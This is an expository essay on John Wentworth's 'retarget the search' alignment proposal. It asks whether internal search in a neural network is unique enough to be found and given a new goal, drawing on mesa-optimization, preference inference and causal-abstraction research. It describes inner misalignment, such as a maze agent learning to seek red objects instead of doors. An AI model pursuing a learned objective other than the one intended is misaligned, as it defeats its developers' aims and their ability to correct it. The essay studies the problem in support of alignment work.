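# Does "retarget the search" depend on search being a unique structure inside a neural network?

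## The proposal and the question of uniqueness

"Retarget the search" is a proposal for AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth published it in August 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Wentworth suggested that if people could read the inside of an AI well enough, they could find the process that searches for plans and point it at a goal of their choosing. In *The Plan* (2025), a yearly statement of research strategy, Wentworth kept the proposal as the last step of a "median plan", with the theory of how minds form concepts as the main bottleneck to reaching it.

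The proposal refers to *the* search, which presupposes that a network contains exactly one such process. That may be false of a real network, or true only under one way of describing it, and it is not obvious how much either case would weaken the plan.

### Networks, policies and planners

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterward. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes between an input and its output, so they change with every input.

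Suppose a network steers an agent through mazes, taking a picture of the maze as input and producing a single step as output. Its policy is the complete rule from situations to actions, however that rule is implemented. It could be a giant lookup table. A planner is a procedure that takes a goal and returns a policy, so it would return different policies for "reach the door" and "reach the coin". Search is a process that considers options and selects one by how well it meets some criterion. A heuristic is a learned shortcut that suggests or scores an option without working out its consequences. For example, "prefer steps that reduce the straight-line distance to the exit" is often good advice in a maze but sometimes leads into a dead end.

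Watching the agent move reveals only its policy. Learning how the network produces that policy requires interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. A common tool is the probe, a small model that researchers train to read some feature off the activations. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) illustrates a known weakness of probes with work on the chess program AlphaZero. A probe that seems to detect "king safety" in the program's activations might instead be tracking the number of pieces on the board, because the two are correlated, and even a feature that is present may play no part in choosing the move. Researchers can get better evidence about causes from an intervention, in which they set an internal variable by hand and observe what changes downstream. But it is hard to change whether a network represents the king as safe without disturbing a good deal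 else. Retargeting the search is a type of intervention called a goal edit, a direct change to activations or weights meant to make the network pursue a different goal.

### What counts as an optimizer

Wentworth took the idea of a search inside a network from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when a trained network would itself be an optimizer. Much later discussion has relied on their definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates (outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

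Both requirements concern internal structure, so reliably producing some outcome is not enough. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm; the human who designed it did the searching. One can still assign the cap an objective based on its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioral objective and concede that arguably every system has one, even if it is only the trivial objective that scores whatever the system does as 1 and everything else as 0. They reserve another term, the mesa-objective, for the criterion that an actual optimizer uses in its search.

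This means that inspecting the network should settle whether it has a goal. It also presupposes that there is a fact about which objective the internals represent. The authors are more tentative about search than their definition suggests. They worry about systems optimizing for a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure for its objective to be coherent. In a footnote, they grant that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

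The distinction between inner and outer alignment comes from the same paper. Training is an optimizer that adjusts the network's weights so that it scores well on a "base objective", such as a reward. If the trained network is also an optimizer (a "mesa-optimizer"), alignment can fail in two places. The outer alignment problem is the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. The inner alignment problem is the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, which the network's own search uses.

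Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with a maze agent that is rewarded for reaching doors. In every training maze the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go efficiently to the red objects. In that case, the network learned the wrong objective even though the reward was correct, because nothing in training distinguished the two objectives.

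### Two assumptions and three steps

Wentworth's proposal is meant to avoid this problem, and it needs two assumptions. One is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *The Plan* (2023) describes roughly as the claim that a wide variety of minds that form in the same environment converge on basically the same internal concepts. If so, the AI will have its own concept of something worth aiming at. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, imitation of humans, and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's openness to correction by people).

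The other assumption is that the system develops a retargetable, general-purpose search process internally. Many readers took "search" to mean generating whole candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is hopelessly slow for most real problems. Wentworth replied the same month in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He defines general-purpose search as anything that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal, and he leaves open how it works inside. It is retargetable because it can be given a different goal. For example, A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, accepts any start and end point on a map. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it works on smaller problems such as the route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a program can solve those with the same procedure and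 a different end point.

Wentworth argues that training would favour such a search process because it is compact. The fewer weights a solution fixes, the larger the share of possible networks that implement it, and the more likely training is to find it. One search process that serves many problems is more compact than a separate rule for each. A good search also calls itself repeatedly on subproblems, so a version that takes the goal as an input has an advantage over one with the goal built in. Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that training in practice favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring short programs. Vendrov added that if most weights were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink a language model like GPT-3 ten- to a hundredfold, but methods at the time achieved perhaps twofold before performance collapsed. The post nonetheless moved Vendrov "substantially"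 towards expecting this kind of search, mainly because of its discussion of general methods for generating heuristics.

In the comments under the original proposal, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, called the assumption a very specific claim about how intelligence works. He thought it was probably false of the systems that matter, partly because those systems may choose plans mostly by heuristics.

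If both assumptions hold, researchers first identify the AI's internal concept for the alignment target and its retargetable search process. They then rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for plans that serve the concept. In the maze agent, they would find the network's concept of a door and whatever works out the route, then write "door" into the place that holds the route's destination. That place is a goal input, an internal variable whose setting determines what the system brings about while the rest of the machinery stays the same.

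Wentworth says that this "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem", because inner misalignment arises when training produces the wrong mesa-objective, and here people set the objective by hand. If the network has separate concepts for redness and doors, it no longer matters that the two coincided throughout training. Outer alignment remains in a slightly altered form, since somebody still has to choose the target, and a search aimed precisely at a badly chosen concept will pursue that concept.

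The proviso about separate concepts matters. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a later reply to the proposal, starts from the observation that systems learn concepts only as precisely as their training requires. A network could have a concept of what its users want that is still imprecise. An AI retargeted to that concept might behave well at first, but as it learned finer concepts, its goal could extend to new cases in any of several ways.

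Wentworth gives several caveats. Finding the target would probably mean composing a description in the AI's internal language rather than picking out a single ready-made concept, and it would take experiments to learn which targets that language can express. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier than "human values". Retargeting would probably have to happen repeatedly during training, while the search was still only half formed, to prevent a misaligned AI from appearing first.

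A more serious caveat is that the method does not seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would mean "game over". Wentworth would want a target that fails gracefully. But the AI should also be competent enough to revise its basic picture of the world without losing track of the target, so a weak system is not automatically safer to try it on. Either assumption could also fail. Wentworth replies that this would probably damage many rival alignment schemes too, and that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The second reply depends on search being necessary for dangerous intelligence, which Wentworth offers only as a possibility.

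### Two readings of "unique"

The instruction to identify "the" search process can mean that only one description of the network's computation is correct and that this description includes a search. It can also mean that the network contains only one copy of the search.

One trained network may fit several descriptions. An observer might describe the maze agent as a planner with a goal, as a store of values for each position with a rule for stepping towards the highest, or as a collection of heuristics. If all three match the facts equally well, the search researchers set out to find is part of the network under one description but not under another.

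Wentworth takes a position on this, or at least on something close to it, in the 2023 version of *The Plan*, under the slogan "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". An ontology here is a way of dividing a subject into parts. On this view, good ontologies have to be discovered, and researchers who pick one for convenience will find that it fits badly and may wrongly conclude that the system is hopelessly complicated. But the same document reports a small experiment that complicates this view. As a toy version of finding an agent inside a physical system, Wentworth had looked for a simple probabilistic model embedded in a set of equations for how the bacterium *E. coli* steers itself towards chemicals. The match turned out to be very underspecified, and Wentworth concluded that the definition had left out constraints that people intuitively assume when they think about agents. That may be right,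 but the experiment alone does not show that adding the missing constraints would leave exactly one answer.

The worry about copies is more of an engineering matter. NicholasKees and janus raise it for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Within a single prediction, information in a transformer passes from layer to layer, and each layer has its own weights, so the network has to learn a subroutine several times if it needs it at several points. If the search relies on a way of evaluating options, the network could contain several separately learned versions of that evaluation method, and editing one would not change the others.

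Even a single search process complicates the phrase "retarget the search", because it calls itself and so has many targets at any moment. When Shah pressed him on which part of such a system the plan would change, Wentworth answered that it should retarget only the "outermost call", the one that works on the overall problem. The calls beneath it have to keep their own temporary goals, such as getting to Sacramento, or the search stops working.

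A network can have either kind of uniqueness without the other. It might contain several copies of a search that every competent observer would describe in the same way. Or a single block of weights might make all the choices, but what it computes could be described in two quite different ways.

Both are stronger than the claim that some search exists in some network, for which there is already decent evidence. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network builds its plans by chaining forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. On one level, the backward chain hits a wall, retreats, and finds another way round. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to stay positive, the chain did not retreat, and the network settled on a route through the wall. This looks a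 lot like search. Yet *Searching for Goals*, a blog post about a different agent, says that the environment in this line of work makes retargeting infeasible. So a network can apparently search without there being a usable way to give the search a new goal.

Finding a search is therefore not enough for Wentworth's plan. It remains open whether editing the goal also requires the search to be unique in either sense, or could work with several copies and several equally good descriptions, as long as some variable inside the network controls what the network brings about.

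## One behaviour, several divisions into goal and planner

A small example shows how the same behaviour can fit several descriptions, and why it matters which is right. Five squares stand in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts on any square and moves one square at a time. The run ends when it reaches its goal, square 5.

Agent A stores a reward of 1 for square 5 and 0 for every other square. At every move it does a minimal form of search, using a map of the row to work out which direction leads to the reward in fewer steps, and then goes that way.

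Agent B stores a score for each square: 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. It steps to whichever neighbouring square has the higher score. Each score is 0.9 times the one to its right (rounded), so a square scores lower the further it is from the goal. B only stores the scores and never calculates them, which makes them heuristics.

Agent C stores the instruction "go right" for each square and has no other machinery.

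All three walk right from wherever they start, so they have the same policy, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. To move A's goal to square 1, so that the run ends there instead, we set the reward of square 1 to 1 and that of square 5 to 0. A then replans and goes left from everywhere.

The same edit to B's list gives the scores 1, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 0. From square 2, B steps left to the new goal, because 1 is higher than 0.81. From square 3, it steps right to square 4, because 0.9 is higher than 0.73. From square 4, it steps back to square 3, because 0.81 is higher than 0. It then alternates between squares 3 and 4 forever, since the three middle scores still reflect the distance to the old goal. To repair B, someone would have to recalculate those three scores too.

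C has no goal to edit. The only way to send it to square 1 is to rewrite each stored move.

So the description "a planner whose goal is square 5" predicts everything B does before the edit but only some of what it does afterwards. Someone who tested the edited B only from square 2 would wrongly conclude that the edit had worked.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

A, B and C are different machines, and a person who could read their lists would see that at once. It is much harder to tell from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out how much harder for the case of people, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do, and it usually assumes that the person acts optimally, or optimally with some random noise. Real people make systematic mistakes,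 so an observer has to infer both what the person wants and how the person gets from wanting to acting.

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's wants as a reward function R, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. Any function p from reward functions to policies counts as a planner, so the planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If p(R) is the person's policy π, the pair (p, R) is called a decomposition of π into a planner and a goal. The observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

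Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. (The theorem has a second half, that any policy a planner is able to return is one it returns for some reward, which is true by definition.)

In the row of squares, an agent that always walks right may therefore have square 1 as its goal and be very bad at getting there. This can happen in quite natural ways. For example, the agent might plan perfectly but use a map that has left and right swapped. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) is about which actions an AI might take, given that its behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world.

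The claim "this agent's goal is square 5" can therefore be true under one division of the agent into goal and planner and false under another that fits the same behaviour.

Some ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows the planner. An agent that plans perfectly would walk right whether it received a reward of 1 at square 5 or a small penalty for every step until it got there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterize this kind of ambiguity for the standard models of how reward produces behaviour. They cite earlier work that reduces it by combining several environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments need not help when the planner is also unknown, because a sufficiently odd planner can account for whatever the agent does in each of them.

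The ambiguity also extends to rewards that differ substantially. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about corrupted reward signals to show how bad a wrong guess could be. For any policy a would-be helper follows, there is some reward function that observation cannot rule out and on which the policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### The degenerate pairs

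Armstrong and Mindermann give three decompositions that work for any policy at all. They call them degenerate, because one half of the pair does all the work and the other half is trivial:

- The *indifferent planner* returns π regardless of the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. The agent has habits and no goals.
- The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The agent's only goal is to do what it does.
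- The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The agent dislikes everything it does and plans perversely, and the two minus signs cancel.

C is most naturally described as an indifferent planner. B also fits the scheme, as a greedy planner whose reward for each step is the score of the square it leads to.

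Retargeting keeps the planner and replaces the reward, whereas someone trying to learn human values from behaviour would keep the reward and discard the planner. Wentworth's plan therefore depends on what each planner would do with a new reward. The table shows this for a reward of 1 for stepping onto square 1 and 0 for every other step.

| Planner | Original reward | Behaviour with the new reward |
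|---|---|---|
| Route planner (agent A) | 1 for reaching square 5 | Left from everywhere |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Right from everywhere, as before |
| Greedy | 1 for each step right, 0 for each step left | Left from square 2, no preference at squares 3 and 4 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for each step right, 0 for each step left | Right from square 2, no preference at squares 3 and 4 |

Every row fits the original behaviour perfectly. Only the route planner makes "find the planner and give it a new goal" a workable instruction.

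### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help rule out the degenerate pairs. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If (p, R) is the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the policy π, then adding an instruction to apply p to R turns a program for the pair into a program for π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the indifferent pair consists of a planner that returns π whatever the reward, and a reward of zero. The shortest program for each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest program for (p, R) by at most a small constant.

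The constant depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could encode any chosen decomposition as the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can express the few operations involved.

If a sensible planner-reward pair (p, R) fits the policy, then so does the pair with both parts negated, in which the reward is −R and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two pairs are about equally complex, so we can hardly use simplicity to tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

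Armstrong and Mindermann consider several repairs to the measure in an appendix. One is to count running time as well as length, but this would not count against the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower if it has to consult the policy once for every available action. It can be made nearly as fast, though, if the planner may read the reward function's source code, detect that it is only the policy in a wrapper, and run the policy directly.

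Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them. For example, a mixed pair could describe the agent in the row as indifferent on squares 1 and 2 and greedy on squares 3 and 4.

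The formal result is only a near tie in program length. For the row of squares, the degenerate pairs are probably shorter than the sensible pair, since "always go right" is a very short program. In a large maze, the shortest program for the agent's moves might well be a route planner plus a destination. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program to produce the policy, which would make them slightly longer than the sensible pair.

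Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for humans the sensible pair of goal and planner is much more complex than the simplest pair. They argue that it has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full decomposition would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple method for making them.

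These arguments show that a sensible division of a human into goal and planner is complicated, but not quite that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the human's behaviour. That program must also be enormous, and it might be the sensible goal and planner pair itself.

A further objection is that the same argument would count against physics, which divides the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. The same history could be described by empty initial conditions and a single law listing everything that happens, and nobody regards this as a crisis for physics. But physicists test their laws on situations with different starting conditions. The corresponding test for a planner would be to give it a different reward, and a person has no obvious place to write one in.

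This also bears on Wentworth's argument that training favours general-purpose search because it is compact. That argument concerns which mechanism training builds. Even if it is right and training built agent A, an observer could not reliably determine this from A's behaviour and a preference for short descriptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" that no amount of observation can supply. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of them, since they routinely judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and often agree. A later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that these assumptions can be simple and still pick out a reasonable reward function.

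### Changing the representation and the process together

Psychologists faced a related problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about what the mind stores when people picture something. Some thought it stores something like a picture, and others thought it stores abstract propositions, like a list of facts about the object. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), John Anderson argued that behavioural experiments could not settle the question, because a claim about a representation predicts almost nothing without a claim about the processes that operate on it. An experiment therefore tests the two together, and a change to one can make up for a change to the other.

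The proof is short. Suppose that a model of the mind encodes a stimulus S with a process E, transforms the result with T, and turns that into a response with D. The response is D(T(E(S))). Now take a different representation and a one-to-one translation f from the old to the new, with an inverse f⁻¹ that translates back. Define new processes as follows:

- E′ encodes the stimulus with E, then applies f.
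- T′ applies f⁻¹, then T, then f.
- D′ applies f⁻¹, then D.

In the new model, every f is followed by an f⁻¹ that undoes it, so the response is still D(T(E(S))). The two models also go through matching steps, so the new one can reproduce reaction times if each of its steps can run fast enough.

Anderson's example is an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty cells and rotates it in small steps until the letter is upright. In the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of lines, lengths and angles, and changes the angles, also in small steps. Anderson saw no reason to consider changing a number slowly more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly.

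The same can be done to agent B. If each score is replaced with 1 minus the score, which gives 0.34, 0.27, 0.19, 0.1 and 0, and the agent steps to the *lower* neighbour, it walks right as before. But somebody who writes a 1 into square 1, assuming that high scores are good, now makes the agent avoid that square. The correct edit is a 0 in square 1 and a 1 in square 5, which has the same effect as the original edit had on B, including the shuttling. Armstrong and Mindermann's double negation works the same way, and the translation there is a change of sign.

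This sort of ambiguity does little harm to retargeting. Every edit to one version has a counterpart in the other, though whoever makes the edit has to know the translation between the two. Anderson had some sympathy with readers who felt that the difference between two models matched in this way was almost meaningless.

The difference between A and B is more serious. Relabelling B's scores will not turn it into A, because nothing in B recalculates the middle scores when the goal moves. The problem for Wentworth's plan therefore comes from descriptions that agree on behaviour but whose internal steps do not match.

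Anderson's argument drew objections at once. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) argued that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He listed the assumption of an invertible translation between rival theories as one of five fallacies, and held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. The argument does depend heavily on that assumption, since a representation that loses some detail cannot mimic one that keeps it. However, Anderson stated the assumption as a condition, and accepted that parsimony and efficiency might rule out some of the rival theories.

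### From behaviour to mechanism

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and Anderson's proof both concern what can be inferred from behaviour, so neither shows that a system has no correct division into parts. Anderson thought that watching the brain at work from the inside would seem to settle whether it uses pictures or propositions, but doubted that anyone would get such direct evidence. Brain imaging has since arrived, but Hauk and Tschentscher (2013) argue in *The Body of Evidence* that its measurements also mix representation with process.

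A neural network is much easier to inspect and change than a brain, because researchers can read every weight and set any activation by hand. With the same access in the row of squares, they could tell A, B and C apart by comparing their lists or by making one edit.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with a game of poker. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. In this hand the two goals are opposites, yet they lead to the same move. Reading Alice's algorithm could reveal which goal she has, since she would use the cards to pursue the first and Bob's behaviour to pursue the second.

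Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest. The variables in a trained network have no names, so it is a separate question whether inspecting the network leaves only one way to divide it into goal and planner.

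## Whether looking inside the network makes the division unique

Causal abstraction is the most developed method for checking whether a trained network's activations implement an algorithm, such as a route planner. It matches the network to a simpler algorithm by checking that interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

### How to match a network to an algorithm

Suppose a flag now marks the goal in the row of five squares, always at square 1 or square 5, and a trained network moves the agent correctly from squares 2, 3 and 4. Three agent positions and two flag positions make six possible inputs.

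The researcher begins with a candidate algorithm that has explicit intermediate steps. Here the algorithm might read the goal square off the flag, compare it with the agent's position, and step towards the goal. Its one inner variable is the goal square.

The next ingredient is an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The simplest map gives each variable its own group of neurons, the individual units whose outputs are the activations. But trained networks tend to spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually rotate the activations first, describing them along new axes that are each a weighted mix of neurons. They then assign each variable to some of those axes. The map must be reversible so that researchers can convert a change along the new axes back into a change in the neurons' activations.

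The researcher then performs interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it would have on another input. For example, they run the network with the agent on square 2 and the flag at square 1, and record the activations that the map assigns to the goal. They run it again with the agent on square 4 and the flag at square 5, and overwrite those activations with the recorded ones. The same swap in the algorithm changes the goal from 5 to 1, so the algorithm steps left. If the network also steps left, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair of inputs.

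Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree. Six inputs make 36 ordered pairs (counting each input paired with itself), so agreement on 27 of them is an accuracy of 75%. Researchers often train the map to maximize this accuracy and then measure it on held-out pairs.

In this example, even an accuracy of 100% would not show whether the network has a goal input or only a heuristic. A rival algorithm with only a heuristic stores "left" or "right" instead of a goal square and moves in that direction. As long as the flag is always at one end or the other, the stored direction changes exactly when the goal square does, so the two algorithms predict the same result for all 36 pairs.

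Inputs with the flag at square 3 would show whether the network stores a goal or a direction, if the network can handle such inputs. The researcher could record the variable with the agent on square 2, where the right move is to go right, and copy it into a run with the agent on square 4. The agent would then go left to square 3 if the network stores a goal, and right if it stores a direction.

Agents A, B and C are harder to test this way because their goal is the same on every input, so each swap would put back the value that was already there. This limits the test's usefulness for Wentworth's purposes, since retargeting may well mean writing in a goal that the network didn't have on any input.

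### Counting the explanations of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list and check every candidate explanation. The tasks were Boolean functions such as XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

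Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour with everything else removed, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match it under interchange interventions. Both methods have two stages, and each stage could have more than one answer. The table gives the results for one XOR network with two inner layers of three neurons each.

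| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding a circuit | 85 circuits reproduce XOR perfectly |
| Interpreting a circuit | Each has 535.8 consistent interpretations on average |
| Choosing an algorithm | Both of the algorithms tested match with 100% accuracy |
| Locating an algorithm | The two algorithms have 159 perfect matches between them |

That makes more than 45,000 interpretations of circuits, not counting trivial variants that swap the labels 0 and 1. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different algorithm.

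The numbers are so large partly because XOR is such a simple task. It has only four inputs, apart from some random noise, so few experiments could distinguish one explanation from another. The circuit test is also easy to pass, because it checks whether a part of the network could perform the task alone, not whether the whole network relies on that part.

A large network trained on a rich task differs from this one in both size and task, and the two differences seem to have opposite effects on the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several Boolean functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although it stopped falling noticeably after four functions. When they widened the inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700.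 Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. In a larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Nobody can list the candidate explanations for a language model, so it is unclear which effect is larger at that scale.

All 159 matches in the XOR network were perfect, so a researcher could have used any of them to control the output in the way the algorithm predicts. Edits can therefore work even when there are many matches, but finding a match doesn't establish that the network runs the matching algorithm.

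### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm then matches any network perfectly under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

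- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with text or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

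These are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

Roughly speaking, the theorem holds because the map, rather than the network, can implement the algorithm. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can act as a table that lists the value of every variable in the algorithm for every input. After a swap, the map can supply whichever activations lead to the answer the algorithm would give. The network only needs to keep a record of the input and have some way to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

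They also trained such maps on the Pythia family of language models. In the task, a sentence introduces two people and says that one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which could not do the task and so did not satisfy the theorem's last assumption.

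Sutter and colleagues do not discuss search, but a search counts as an algorithm here as long as the network has enough layers for its steps. A maze network that relies entirely on heuristics might make the same moves as a route planner. Some map would then match it perfectly to the route planner, and another would match it to a list of stored moves. If any map were allowed, "the network runs a search" would be true of every large enough network that behaves like a searcher, so it would add nothing about the inside of the network to a description of its behaviour.

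Such a match also would not help anyone retarget the network. The map covers particular goals because it already contains the right responses for them. For a new goal, someone would have to work out the right moves themselves and add them to the map.

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute for decades. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that if a physical system implements a computation whenever its successive states can be paired with the computation's successive states, then almost everything implements almost every computation. Even a rock would qualify, because it passes through a series of states that we can label however we like. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computation has parts that affect one another, and that a system implements it only if the system has corresponding parts with the same pattern of cause and effect, including in situations that never come up.

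Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer causal abstraction as a precise version of this kind of answer. They also recognize Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger form of Putnam's argument. The theorem shows that any network can be matched to any algorithm even if the match must satisfy Chalmers's requirements about parts and causes, because the map determines what counts as a part.

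### Which maps to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, in particular linear ones, which use only weighted sums of activations. The theorem does not apply to linear maps. They may also be the right maps to use, because if a weighted sum is enough to read off a piece of information, later layers can probably read it off easily too. But Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use clearly non-linear codes. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model.

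A less rigid option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. The results of Sutter and colleagues give this some support. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before it began. Maps with one or two layers reached it only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task. So the complexity of the map needed for a match does seem to reflect something about the network. However, Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy, and they admit that they cannot formally justify the intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy.

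I expect simplicity to be more useful here than it was for behaviour, where Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs needed only a few extra instructions. An eight-layer map is much more complex than a rotation, but linear maps can also mislead.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, demonstrate this with a rule that no competent language model would follow: use a singular verb after a masculine subject ("the man is") and a plural verb after a feminine one ("the woman are"). A model's activations may well differ along one direction according to the subject's gender, while pushing them along an unrelated direction makes a plural verb more likely. A linear map can combine the two directions into a single variable. Replacing that variable's value with the one from a sentence about a woman then changes the gender component, which the map converts into a push towards "are".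 The intervention has the effect the rule predicts, although the model never uses gender in this way.

They found such a variable in a Pythia model using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two axes. Rotations alone had some effect but did not match the rule consistently. A proof that requires stricter conditions shows that rotations can be misleading too.

Their other example is more worrying because the rule is plausible. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one, and would get 81 instead of 91 without it. Using the same type of map, the researchers found a "carry" variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that changed its answers in this way. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The variable could control the answer, but the model apparently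 depended on it very little. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The same thing could happen with goals. A map might combine a direction that registers where the coin is with an unrelated direction that makes the agent turn left. The result would look like a goal input in a network that has none. A researcher would need to check both whether changing the supposed goal has the right effect and whether the network does worse without it.

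Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a permissive definition of implementation, under which a network may implement many algorithms, rather than restricting maps in advance. They add that few of these algorithms explain much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do on new inputs or after further training.

In their example, a child looks at two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching pictures or neither does. Suppose the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the two answers. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to do the task with arrows straight away. A map fitted only to the original pictures would give no reason to expect this.

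By this standard, the 100% match to untrained language models looks much less impressive. Sutter and colleagues also trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, where its accuracy was low. The map had fitted the training names rather than a general rule in the network.

The drawback is that the best description now depends on what one wants to predict. Geiger and colleagues accept this because they think explanations should suit the interests of the people who use them. This dependence does not seem like much of a problem for Wentworth's plan, where the thing to predict is what the network will do if someone writes in a new goal. Two descriptions that always give the same prediction about that are equally good for retargeting, even if only one describes the process as a search.

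### Conditions that restore uniqueness

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that whether an explanation is unique depends on the network, on which questions the explanation has to answer, and on which explanations are allowed. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly, as with the flag at square 3. Preferring simpler explanations can also help, but in one of the paper's examples the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other, so this preference doesn't rule out either one.

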